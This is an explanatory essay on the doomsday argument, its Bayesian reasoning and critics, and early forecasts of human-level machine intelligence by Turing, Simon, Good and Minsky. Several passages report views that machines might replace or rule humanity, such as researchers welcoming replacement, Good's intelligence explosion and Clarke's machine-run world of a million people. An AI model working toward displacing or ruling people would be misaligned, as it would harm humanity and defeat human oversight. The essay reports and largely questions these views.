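# Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence and the doomsday argument

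## Why would the date of thinking machines bear on human survival?

A machine has human-level intelligence if it can do the intellectual work of a typical human. Researchers and futurists have forecast the arrival of such machines since 1950, usually for a few decades later. The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how many humans will ever live. It starts from one observation, roughly how many people were born before us, and its conclusion is that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise have thought.

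Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence and the doomsday argument concern the same period of the future. The forecasts came from computer science and the argument from cosmology and philosophy, and for a long time few people worked on both. The doomsday argument is about how many humans are yet to be born, and that number may be very different if machines overtake humans within this century.

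### What the forecasts are forecasts of

"The intellectual work of a typical human" is hard to define precisely. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* emphasizes breadth, since one ordinary person can play a variety of games, serve on a jury and plan for a retirement decades away. A program that only plays chess, however well, falls short. The article also says that nobody really understands what "intelligence" means, which makes any predicted date uncertain. Forecasters have also used different definitions, so two of them can predict different years without actually disagreeing.

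The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect that would far outdo even the most gifted people at nearly everything, from original work in science to wise judgement and getting on with others. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and he left open whether it would be conscious. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify, however much they achieve collectively, because they are not intellects and are worse than a single person at many things, such as holding a conversation. Any superintelligent machine would also meet the standard for human-level intelligence, so the date of human-level machines is the earliest possible date for superintelligent ones.

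### The doomsday argument in outline

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Ontario, put the argument to general readers in a magazine article, *The end is nigh* (1996). He wrote that because the world's population has exploded, roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out in the next century, we will have occupied a rather ordinary place in human history, along with a large share of everyone who ever lived. If humans last far longer, perhaps one in 10,000 will have lived when we did. If they settle the whole galaxy, which Leslie thought might take only a few million years, the share is perhaps less than one in ten million. He argued that we should hesitate to believe ourselves so exceptional when a less flattering explanation is easily available.

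As a comparison, Leslie imagined that 100,000 technological civilisations of about equal size will arise during the life of the universe. One of them has to be the earliest, but if everyone believed they lived in it, only about one person in 100,000 would be right.

The cosmologist Brandon Carter came up with the doomsday argument in the early 1980s, a decade after he stated the anthropic principle, which says that observers can only find themselves in places and times that permit observers. Carter never published the argument, according to Lubbock in *The Odds on Doomsday*. Leslie heard about it through academic gossip and set it out in print in 1989. The Princeton astrophysicist Richard Gott discovered it independently and published his version in *Nature* in 1993. In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) named a fourth proponent, the physicist Holger Bech Nielsen.

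Leslie's figure of one in ten is on the high side. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have been born so far and that those alive in 2022 make up 6.8 per cent of them, which is nearer one in fifteen. The total is uncertain. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* used older Bureau data, which begin 50,000 years ago, and got 93 billion by one method and more than 140 billion by a cruder one. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reported a failed attempt to reproduce the Bureau's method and questioned its assumption that pre-industrial lives were very short. These problems do little to weaken the argument, because Leslie was comparing roughly one in ten with one in ten thousand, and an error of a factor of two hardly matters when the figures differ by a factor of a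 thousand.

The long futures deserve more suspicion. The article refers to humanity surviving "for many more centuries at its present size", but centuries are too short to make today's population a tiny fraction of all humans. The Bureau's figures for 2022 imply about 135 million births a year. At that rate, today's population would be one in a hundred of all humans after another 5,000 years, and one in 10,000 after nearly 600,000 years. So the argument has enormous force against a settled galaxy but only moderate force against a few more millennia on Earth.

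Readers tend to object that a Roman could have said the same. The lawyer and essayist John Reilly raised this in his review of Leslie's book (*The Long View*, 1998). According to Reilly, Leslie answers that the Roman would have been right to find an early position improbable, but he happened to be early, and the population explosion has since changed the odds. Reilly's response was "Well, maybe". Leslie's answer looks better if one counts births rather than people alive at the time. By the Bureau's estimates, about 55 billion people had been born by the year 1, and about 62 billion have been born since. A Roman of that date therefore has a birth rank, or position in the sequence of all humans ever born, close to the middle so far. If he had guessed that the total would not be vastly larger than 55 billion, he would not yet have been badly wrong.

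### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Reilly illustrates the reasoning with a lottery. You hold a ticket and don't know how many people entered. You think it 98 per cent likely that there were 1,000 entrants and 2 per cent likely that there were only ten. Your ticket is then among the first three drawn.

The 2 per cent is your prior for the small lottery: the probability you gave it before the evidence came in. In a lottery of ten, your ticket had three chances in ten of coming out so early. In a lottery of 1,000 it had three in a thousand. The evidence is therefore a hundred times more probable if the lottery is small, and that figure of 100 is the likelihood ratio. To update, multiply the odds by it:

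prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

2 : 98 × 100 = 200 : 98

Odds of 200 to 98 equal a probability of about 67 per cent. This is the posterior, the probability you should give the small lottery once you have seen your ticket.

In the doomsday argument, the small lottery corresponds to a short human history, the large lottery to a long one, and the early ticket to our early birth rank. The example also shows why Reilly read the book as a way of recalculating risks and not as a proof that the end is near, since the likelihood ratio only multiplies the prior odds. The same early ticket would raise a prior of one in a thousand for the small lottery to 9 per cent, and a prior of 10 per cent to 92 per cent.

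Somebody mixed the tickets and drew one out, but nobody drew you from an urn of all humans past and future. The most disputed step in the argument is the assumption that you may reason as though somebody had.

### Leslie on computers

Leslie's account already included machines. *The end is nigh* covers nuclear war, germ warfare, ozone loss, runaway warming and several exotic possibilities, including "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything. Leslie thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries off and called ordinary full-sized computers "the main threat in the near future". That remark directly follows the passage on grey goo and contrasts two sorts of machine, so Leslie probably did not mean that computers were a greater threat than nuclear weapons.

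Leslie had several worries about computers. They helped control nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments kept secret. They ran information systems that people increasingly depended on and that might fail catastrophically. And people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Leslie reported that several of these researchers thought it might then be a good thing if computers replaced all of us, since computers could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that computers might soon be working towards it too.

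The article names none of these people, but its description of them was fair. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995) that robots would surpass humanity "in mind and body" in about fifty years. In his earlier book *Mind Children*, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, he wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", a prospect he did not regard as oblivion. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further in *After The Humans Are Gone*, arguing that the best outcome for people and for the rest of life on the planet would be for humans to build intelligent machines and then die out. Leslie later cited *Mind Children* in *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, which restated his case for the journal *Philosophy*.

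Computers have a smaller place in Leslie's book *The end of the world* (1996). The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced its list of dangers in his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). "Disasters connected with computers" is fourth of nine man-made risks that people often fail to recognise, between nanotechnology and a catch-all entry for other technologies. The abstract of *Risking human extinction* (1999) mentions replacement more explicitly, listing "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable" among the threats.

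Leslie did not think it desirable. He suspected "bad philosophy" behind the enthusiasm, because he was far from sure that a computer, however smart, would ever be conscious and so have a life worth living.

### How a forecast changes the argument

A forecast of thinking machines within decades can affect this reasoning in three ways, and they do not all push in the same direction.

Most directly, a forecast of early thinking machines can raise the prior probability of early extinction. If machines might kill us, and might exist by 2050, then an early end was more likely than we thought before we considered our birth rank, and the likelihood ratio multiplies that higher figure. The date also matters because it affects how many humans will ever be born. The Population Reference Bureau projects that about 121 billion humans will have been born by 2050. If machines ended the species then, people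 alive in 2022 would be about one in fifteen of all humans, which is the sort of ordinary position Leslie had in mind. If the machines took another 10,000 years to arrive, at the present rate of births, those people would be about one in 180, so equally lethal but much later machines fit our position considerably less well.

Estimating the risk of extinction, however, requires the probability that thinking machines would destroy us as well as the date they will arrive. Leslie's article gives no separate figure for that probability. It gives an overall risk of extinction within five centuries, which he put at about 5 per cent before the doomsday argument and 40 per cent after it. Bracewell complained that in the book, too, Leslie declined to combine the separate risks as an actuary would. This makes it awkward to revise Leslie's estimate in the light of newer forecasts. His list of dangers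 already included computers, so simply adding a further allowance for them would count some of the same risk twice.

A forecast can also suggest a reason other than catastrophe why few humans would be born later. People might upload their minds into computers, stop having children because machines had taken over the work of civilisation, or give way to machine successors over several generations. Birth rank is evidence only about the total number of human births, and a peaceful succession completed in 2050 would leave the same total as a nuclear war that killed everyone that year. Our early birth rank is equally probable in either case, so it doesn't change their relative probability, which depends on the priors. Someone could therefore accept the doomsday argument in full, be convinced by forecasts of a peaceful succession, and not expect a disaster.

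A contributor to an internet mailing list made a similar suggestion to Bostrom in 1998. If people lived enormously long lives and had very few children, we could be halfway through the sequence of human births and still have billions of years to go. Bostrom wrote in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"* (1998) that this would be an interesting result if it were right, but that it would seem to refute the idea that the future holds a great many intelligent beings. He also doubted that it escaped the doomsday argument, because arguably one should count stretches of experience rather than people, and a few people who live for billions of years have a great many of those.

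Bostrom's worry about numbers raises the remaining possibility, that a forecast of thinking machines may also be a forecast of a vast population of new minds. Software can be copied, and machines could live in places where humans can't. Reilly allowed that either humanity or "conscious entities of its devising" might do the colonising in the long future that Leslie hoped for. If those entities belong in the count, a populous machine future would make us extraordinarily early, and the doomsday argument becomes evidence against forecasts of such a future. For this reason, Bostrom had revived the subject on the same list a year before that exchange, after an earlier discussion there was inconclusive. The list's members were largely transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits, and in *The Doomsday argument* (1997) he warned them that the argument could refute the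 core of their world-view.

A future full of thinking machines would refute the doomsday argument only if machine minds count as observers. If Leslie was right to doubt that computers would be conscious, they may not count. A galaxy full of them would then add nothing to the total number of observers, and our early birth rank would be no evidence against such a galaxy.

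## How does the doomsday argument work?

The doomsday argument needs a rule to take the place of the lottery draw. The usual one is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom formulated. Under the SSA, you should reason as though someone had picked you at random from all observers. The cosmologist Ken Olum explains the rule this way in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), where he makes it the starting point of his own critique. The set of observers you are picked from is called the reference class. Philosophers dispute who belongs in it, and thinking machines are one of the hard cases, but for now it will mean all humans, past, present and future.

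Suppose that N humans will ever live. Each birth rank from 1 to N belongs to exactly one of them. If you reason as a random sample, you have no more reason to expect one of these ranks than another, so they are all equally probable for you. The probabilities must add up to 1, so each of them is 1/N:

P(your rank is r, given a total of N) = 1/N if r is no larger than N, and 0 if it is larger

Any birth rank that is possible under both a small and a large total number of humans is therefore more probable under the small total, by a factor equal to the large total divided by the small one. For totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, this likelihood ratio is 1,000. The ratio is the same for every such rank, so the third human ever born and the 60 billionth would have equally strong evidence for the smaller total.

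Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, argues that your rank favors the smaller total because it is more probable on that hypothesis than on the other, not because it is improbable in itself. He is answering the objection that every particular rank is improbable, and more improbable the more people there are, so it may seem that anyone at all could infer a small population. You might have had a rank of 300 billion, which would have ruled out the smaller total. Since your rank could have ruled out that total but didn't, it makes that total more likely.

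Leslie usually makes the point more loosely, asking whether our position would be "ordinary" or "exceptional". Mark Greenberg, reviewing Leslie's book for the London Review of Books in 1999, showed that this is not quite the right question. Suppose an urn contains either 20 names or 40, and yours is the 20th to come out. The chance of that is one in 20 if the urn holds 20 names and one in 40 if it holds 40, so the evidence favours the smaller number by two to one. Judging by typicality would lead you to favour the larger number, because 20th is in the middle of 40 but at the end of 20.

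### Two possible totals

Bostrom works through an example in which humanity will number either 200 billion in all or 200 trillion. He gives the smaller total a prior of 5 per cent and the larger one 95 per cent, and takes about 60 billion as our birth rank. The Population Reference Bureau's 117 billion would serve just as well, since it is also below 200 billion. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior for the smaller total:

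(0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion)

Multiplying above and below the line by 200 trillion turns this into

50 ÷ (50 + 0.95) ≈ 0.98

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability of the short history from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent. Olum notes that its posterior will be close to 1 unless the prior was about one in a thousand or less. A prior of one in a thousand gives a posterior of 50 per cent, and a prior of one in ten thousand still gives 9 per cent.

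The result depends just as much on the choice of the larger total. If that total is two trillion instead of 200 trillion, the likelihood ratio falls to 10, and the same 5 per cent prior rises only to about 34 per cent. In reality more than two totals are possible, so the general rule is to divide the prior probability of each total by that total and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This removes nearly all of the probability from enormous totals and much less from moderately large ones.

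### Taking away the draw

The arithmetic is easy to accept for urns. In Bostrom's version, one urn contains ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards. A coin toss decides which urn you use, and you draw ball number 7. The two urns were equally likely before the draw, but ball 7 is 100,000 times more probable from the small urn, so the probability that you have the small urn is now 99.999 per cent. A single draw can be very strong evidence, even if many people feel that a sample of one is too small to matter.

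Greenberg pointed out two conditions that the urn must meet. First, every ball must have an equal chance of being drawn. If the urn holds either ten balls or a hundred, but balls 11 to 100 are heavy and lie out of reach at the bottom, drawing ball 3 is no evidence about the number of balls. Second, the ball drawn must be one that would have been in the urn even if the urn had been small. If a ten-ball urn might contain any ten of the numbers from 1 to 100, drawing ball 3 is also no evidence, because its chance of being drawn is one in a hundred either way. Greenberg denied that humans meet these conditions. This objection belongs with the case for the rival rule on how to reason from one's own existence.

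Defenders of self-sampling therefore need cases that are more like our own situation than an urn is. Bostrom's chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* collects several, which become steadily less like a lottery.

In Bostrom's dungeon thought experiment, the whole world consists of 100 cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and the prisoners know this but can't see the colour of their own. Bostrom argues that each prisoner should think their cell is blue with a probability of 90 per cent, and most of the people he asked agreed. The prisoners can reason as if they had been assigned to cells at random, even if they have been there since birth or since the beginning of the universe, as long as they know nothing that would link them to a colour.

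One argument for the 90 per cent is that if every prisoner bets on blue, ninety of them win, whereas if they all toss coins, only about fifty do. Bostrom admits that this argument is incomplete. A rule that gave each prisoner the right answer by name would make all hundred win, but no prisoner could know which of the many possible rules of that kind was the right one. His better argument is that if the prisoners all assign the same probability to blue, only a value of 90 per cent prevents an outsider from arranging bets that are certain to cost them money as a group.

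The prisoners all live at the same time, unlike the humans in the doomsday argument. Leslie addresses this difference by imagining an experimenter who gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people several centuries later. You have an emerald and don't know which century you are in. If all the recipients bet on the later century, 5,000 win and three lose, so the later century is the sensible bet. In another case, the experimenter rears a batch of three people of one sex and, much later, a batch of 5,000 of the other. You know that you are female but not which sex the large batch was. Leslie concludes that it was almost certainly female. He rejects the objection that a woman was bound to find herself female whatever the size of her batch. If he is right, you can reason as if you were randomly selected from a group that includes people who live at other times and people who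 differ from you in ways as basic as sex.

In all these cases the number of people is fixed and known. The doomsday argument requires comparing futures with different numbers of people, and Bostrom designed his incubator thought experiment to test that step. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On tails, it makes one room containing a man with a black beard. On heads, it makes two rooms, each containing a man, one with a black beard and the other with a white beard. You wake in a dark room, knowing all this. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black.

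A black beard was certain if the coin landed tails. If it landed heads you could have been either man, so by self-sampling the probability of a black beard was one half. Starting from even odds, the probability of tails rises to two thirds. (People who accept the self-indication assumption, by which one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers, start from different odds and end up at one half.)

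The beard seems to be evidence of some kind, because a white beard would have proved that the coin landed heads. If one possible observation would raise the probability of heads, the other must lower it, or your beliefs are inconsistent. This reasoning establishes only the direction of the change. To calculate its size, you must also assume that, given heads, you were equally likely to be either man, which is the self-sampling assumption again. The size matters to the doomsday argument because a very small shift towards early extinction would be of little interest.

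Leslie has a version of the incubator thought experiment that uses birth ranks instead of beards, which Bostrom discusses as the amnesia chamber. You are in isolation and have forgotten when you were born. Learning that your birth rank was high enough would prove that many people will exist, so learning that it is low must be evidence that few will. In 1996 Bostrom thought our real situation was not importantly different. We have always known roughly when we live, but he thought the important question was whether we had fully taken that evidence into account, and most people who think about the human future have never considered what their birth rank implies.

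Bostrom was more doubtful in the later book. He argues there that applying the result to us requires a situation in which we know everything relevant about the dangers facing humanity but nothing about our birth rank. In his example, scientists report that ours is one of a million intelligent species. You then don't know your rank among all observers, so you reason as if you were a random one. Later the scientists conclude that we are alone, so you have to take your actual rank into account again. But you knew all along that you were about the 60 billionth human, so a sceptic can agree to be ignorant about where our species comes among the others and still refuse to treat every position within it as equally probable. Bostrom calls this a "loose end" and leaves it to the reader's intuitions. He thinks that most objections to the doomsday argument are mistaken, but that the argument fails in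 the end.

### Where the prior comes from

The 5 per cent prior has to come from an estimate based on actual threats to human survival, because these experiments don't supply it. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom writes that such an estimate is the only legitimate source for the prior, and that people who accept the doomsday argument should start from the same one as people who don't.

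Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, two critics of the doomsday argument, overlooked prior probabilities when they claimed that the argument would lead you to expect to die before finishing their article. They proposed numbering the minutes of your life from the moment you learned that the argument could apply to your own lifespan. You would be in the first of those minutes, so by doomsday reasoning you should not expect many more. Bostrom replies that a healthy reader's prior probability of dying in the next half hour is so small that even a considerable increase would leave it small. He also doubts that the argument applies here, because we have plenty of information about how long other people live.

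Korb and Oliver also argued that one can postpone doomsday as far as one likes by considering more possible totals. If every total up to some maximum has the same prior, the expected size of humanity grows with the maximum. Bostrom points out that this would defeat any forecast of extinction, including those that don't use birth ranks. For example, someone frightened by the Cuban missile crisis could have reassured themselves by adding more hypotheses. He also considers the uniform prior implausible, because he thinks a total between 100 billion and 500 billion is far more probable than one in a similarly wide range near 10^20.

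### Leslie's estimates

In *The end is nigh*, Leslie set his own prior for extinction within five centuries at 5 per cent. He called the figure a "guesstimate" but said it had some basis. He worried, for instance, that nuclear weapons were spreading to poor nations, and that a country might vaccinate its own people before a germ attack, only for the vaccine to fail. He cited myxomatosis, which killed 998 of every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia. He also considered whether a particle accelerator could destroy the galaxy by disturbing the vacuum of space, since some physicists expected the necessary energies to be attainable within two centuries.

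After considering the doomsday argument, he raised the 5 per cent to 40. Odds of 5 to 95 had become odds of 40 to 60, and dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio that his change of mind implies:

(40/60) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 12.7

This ratio is far below the 1,000 in Bostrom's example, which raised the same prior to 98 per cent. Leslie's comparisons of one in ten with one in 10,000, or with one in ten million, also suggest much higher ratios, of 1,000 and one million.

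The article doesn't explain the difference, but his other writings contain a reason. In the abstract of *Risking human extinction*, Leslie refers to accepting the argument in a "weakened form" that allows for the world probably being indeterministic. In a deterministic world, the total number of humans who will ever live is already settled, like the number of balls in an urn before anyone draws, but in an indeterministic world there may not yet be a settled total for us to be a sample from. In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, Leslie (2008) went further, suggesting that the argument might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in such a world.

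Leslie's Shooting Room puzzle shows why he made this allowance. A group of people enters a room and someone throws two dice. On a double six, everyone in the room is shot and the game ends. Otherwise they leave unharmed and a group ten times larger comes in. However long the game lasts, about 90 per cent of all the people who enter will die, because the last group is so much bigger than the earlier ones put together. The puzzle is whether a person in the room has a 90 per cent chance of dying or a one in 36 chance, which is the probability of a double six.

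Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock concluded in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (1999) that only the argument for one in 36 is valid on the standard theory of probability. The economist Robin Hanson had already come to accept the same answer on the mailing list where Bostrom discussed doomsday. In *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room* (1996), Hanson wrote that Leslie accepted the shooting room as a counter-example but denied that our own situation was like it. Hanson thought Leslie was confused about why it was a counter-example, because Leslie attributed this to indeterminism.

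Olum reconstructs Leslie's concern more sympathetically, using an example in which an experimenter must fill ten rooms before a coin toss decides whether she fills another 990. If nothing yet determines how the coin will land, she can't predict how many rooms will eventually be occupied, so she can't give you an equal chance of being in each of them. Olum suspects that this difficulty is what worries Leslie, but he rejects the doomsday argument for other reasons and would do so even in a deterministic world.

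An allowance for an open future could easily produce a figure like Leslie's. Suppose you think there is a 38 per cent chance that the argument applies in full, which gives the 98 per cent in Bostrom's example, and a 62 per cent chance that it doesn't apply, which leaves the original 5 per cent. The weighted average is about 40 per cent. Leslie's article contains no such calculation, and nothing suggests he made one, but these weights fit someone who thought the world was probably indeterministic.

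Another reason to expect a smaller shift, unrelated to determinism, is that humans might survive the next five centuries but die out in the sixth. Their total number would then not be much larger than if they had died out slightly earlier, and our birth rank would be nearly as probable. Suppose that such endings account for 8 per cent of the probability of surviving the five centuries. Then our rank is at least about 8 per cent as probable if humanity survives them as if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio can't be much more than 12.5, even if humanity spreads across the galaxy in every other future in which it survives. Bostrom's example reaches 98 per cent partly because it leaves out every total between 200 billion and 200 trillion.

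Leslie expected a safer period after the dangerous one. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen quotes him as calling the next century and a half "a period of grave danger" in 1998, with an excellent chance of surviving for very many millennia after that. An excellent chance of survival is still compatible with an 8 per cent risk of extinction in the later period.

Later writers often give Leslie's estimate as 30 per cent, not 40. The 40 per cent comes from the magazine article, published in February 1996. The 30 per cent is inferred from the book, published the following month, which calls the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent" (quoted in Bracewell's review for Times Higher Education). Taken literally, this makes 30 per cent the lowest risk Leslie had in mind, so the two figures don't conflict. If the 30 per cent also started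 from a prior of 5 per cent, the implied likelihood ratio is about 8.

Leslie's later statements are vaguer. In the 1999 abstract, he wrote that humans "may well have a good chance" of surviving the next five centuries. In *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, he conceded that how to apply the principle was controversial, and concluded only that the chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high". That claim is easier to defend than any percentage for the next 500 years, because the likelihood ratio would be enormous for a settled galaxy but not for a few more centuries on Earth.

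According to Bostrom, Leslie hoped these numbers would lead people to take the risk more seriously and do more to reduce it, for example by pushing for nuclear disarmament, rather than to despair. Such efforts could still help, because with a likelihood ratio of 12.7, cutting the prior risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would lower the posterior risk from 40 per cent to about 11 per cent.

### Gott's formula

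Richard Gott's 1993 version, which he called the "delta t argument", uses only the length of time that something has already lasted, without a list of dangers. If nothing is special about the moment when you observe the thing, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere between the thing's beginning and end.

Call the total duration T and the part already past t. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and there is a 95 per cent chance that it lies between 0.025 and 0.975. If only 2.5 per cent of the duration is over, the remaining 97.5 per cent is 39 times as long as the past. If 97.5 per cent is over, the remainder is one 39th of the past. So, with 95 per cent confidence,

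t/39 < time remaining < 39t

For a species that has existed for 200,000 years, the time remaining is between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years.

Gott's best-known success was the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969 when it was about eight years old. His formula predicted that it would last between ten weeks and 312 more years, and it fell twenty years later. A prediction with such a wide range is likely to be right. But the narrower 50 per cent interval, from a third of the past duration to three times it, was also correct, running from under three years to 24. Gott recognised some limits to the method. You can't use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, since you are there because the marriage is beginning.

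Because the human population has grown so much, a randomly chosen person is far more likely than a randomly chosen year to fall late in our history so far. Bostrom therefore applies the formula to births instead of years. If there have been 60 billion births so far, there should be between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. The Bureau's figure of 117 billion past births gives a range of 3 billion to about 4.6 trillion, which would take between 22 and about 34,000 years at the present rate of 135 million births a year.

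The near-term forecast depends heavily on whether the formula is applied to years or births. Measured in years, humanity has about a one in 400 chance of dying out within five centuries. Measured in births, and assuming a constant birth rate, the chance is about 37 per cent. This is close to Leslie's 40 per cent only by coincidence, since he started from an estimate of particular dangers, which Gott's method ignores.

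Gott's formula contains a prior, although he didn't state one. Suppose you start by thinking that the total duration is as likely to lie between 10,000 and 100,000 years as between 100,000 and a million, and so on for every factor of ten. The prior density is then proportional to 1/T. Self-sampling multiplies it by another 1/T, so the chance that the total will exceed k times the past is exactly 1/k. For k = 40, the upper end of Gott's interval, this is 2.5 per cent. Anyone who uses the formula for the human species is in effect adopting this prior, whatever they know about nuclear weapons or germ warfare.

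Bostrom thinks the crucial flaw in Gott's method is that it leaves out what else we know about the thing whose future it forecasts. If you belonged to a gang that was going to blow up Stonehenge tonight, you would not forecast its future from its age. Gott could restrict the method to things about which we know nothing except their age, but then it wouldn't apply to humanity. Bostrom also objects that a visitor to the Berlin Wall might have come before it was built or after it fell. Finding it standing is therefore some evidence that it lasts a long time, and Gott's formula leaves out that evidence.

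The philosopher Elliott Sober goes further than Bostrom and rejects Leslie's version as well as Gott's. In *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, Sober (2003) treats both as resting on claims about how our observations are sampled, which should have testable consequences. He tested some of these consequences and concluded that the evidence counts against both versions.

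## What did the first AI researchers predict?

Anyone who applies the doomsday argument must first estimate the dangers ahead, and for thinking machines that estimate depends partly on when they will arrive. The first people to suggest dates were mostly those trying to build such machines. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the early forecasts to their original texts and put the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. Some forecasts were about a machine that could pass for human in a short conversation, others about one that could do any job, and others about one far cleverer than any person.

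### Turing's fifty years

Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and proposed replacing it with a test called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen computer, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting this right after five minutes.

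Turing's target is fairly easy to meet. An interrogator who tossed a coin would be right half the time, and the machine could meet the target even if seven in ten interrogators identified it correctly. A program might also keep up a conversation for five minutes without being able to do most human work. Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

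Turing admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", but offered some estimates. He put the brain's storage capacity at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits and favoured the lower end. He guessed that 10^9 would be enough for the imitation game, because he thought the brain used most of its capacity for visual memories. Engineers could already build a store of 10^7 binary digits, and parts of their machines worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. So he expected the hardware to be adequate and thought the main problem would be writing the program.

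Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He reckoned that some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if they threw nothing away:

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 billion digits

That is about the storage he had allowed for. He doesn't claim to have derived his date this way, and he may have chosen sixty workers to fit the fifty years. In any case, he hoped to work faster by programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He had tried teaching one such machine with rewards and punishments, but considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the game.

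### Simon and "any work that a man can do"

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was more confident. In a 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell, he said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that the range of problems they could handle would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the text as the journal *Operations Research* printed it the following year. Simon set no date for that general claim, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

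Herbert Simon's most famous forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates it to 1965, but Muehlhauser gives 1960, which would move the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence at all. In the same passage, Simon says that people will keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as handling objects on rough ground and dealing with others face to face. This is a weak reason for doubt, because a worker has a comparative advantage in whatever he is least bad at relative to others, so people would have one even if machines did every job better. A stronger reason is that Simon expected people to be only "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of organisations, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of his prediction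 that machines would be able to do everything.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good predicted much more than Simon did. In a 1965 article he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to what Bostrom later called superintelligence. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He expected it to follow soon after the first really capable machine, because people could use that machine to design a better one, leading to an "explosion" of scientific progress.

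Muehlhauser collected Good's other forecasts. In 1959 Good thought a useful artificial brain would probably be built within a century. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of the intelligence explosion and put the cost at between about $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

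Good argued from evolution that a human baby is the product of billions of years, but our ancestors have been human for only about a million of them. He concluded that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, matching a human baby would mostly be a matter of expense, and matching a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. But most of evolution's time may have gone into things that engineers find easy or don't need. The argument also doesn't imply a date, and Good called his own dates guesses.

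The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke brought these ideas to a wider public in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968). He quoted Good's remark that an ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need make". Good had also compared building one to playing with fire, which once helped us keep the other animals at bay, and Clarke replied that this time we might be the other animals. Clarke guessed that the best human population in a world run by machines would be no more than a million. A million people living 80 years each would add only about 12.5 billion births over a million years, roughly a tenth of the number so far. Humanity could then last an extremely long time without making our birth rank look unusually early.

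### Minsky and the *Life* article

Marvin Minsky of MIT was usually vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his and his readers' lifetime. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". But Clarke also quotes him in Playboy as saying that it is "hard to say how close we are" to the point where machines show intuition and consciousness. Clarke gives no source, so the quotation is second-hand.

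In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, a date Minsky denied giving. According to Darrach, the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and said they would need fifteen years.

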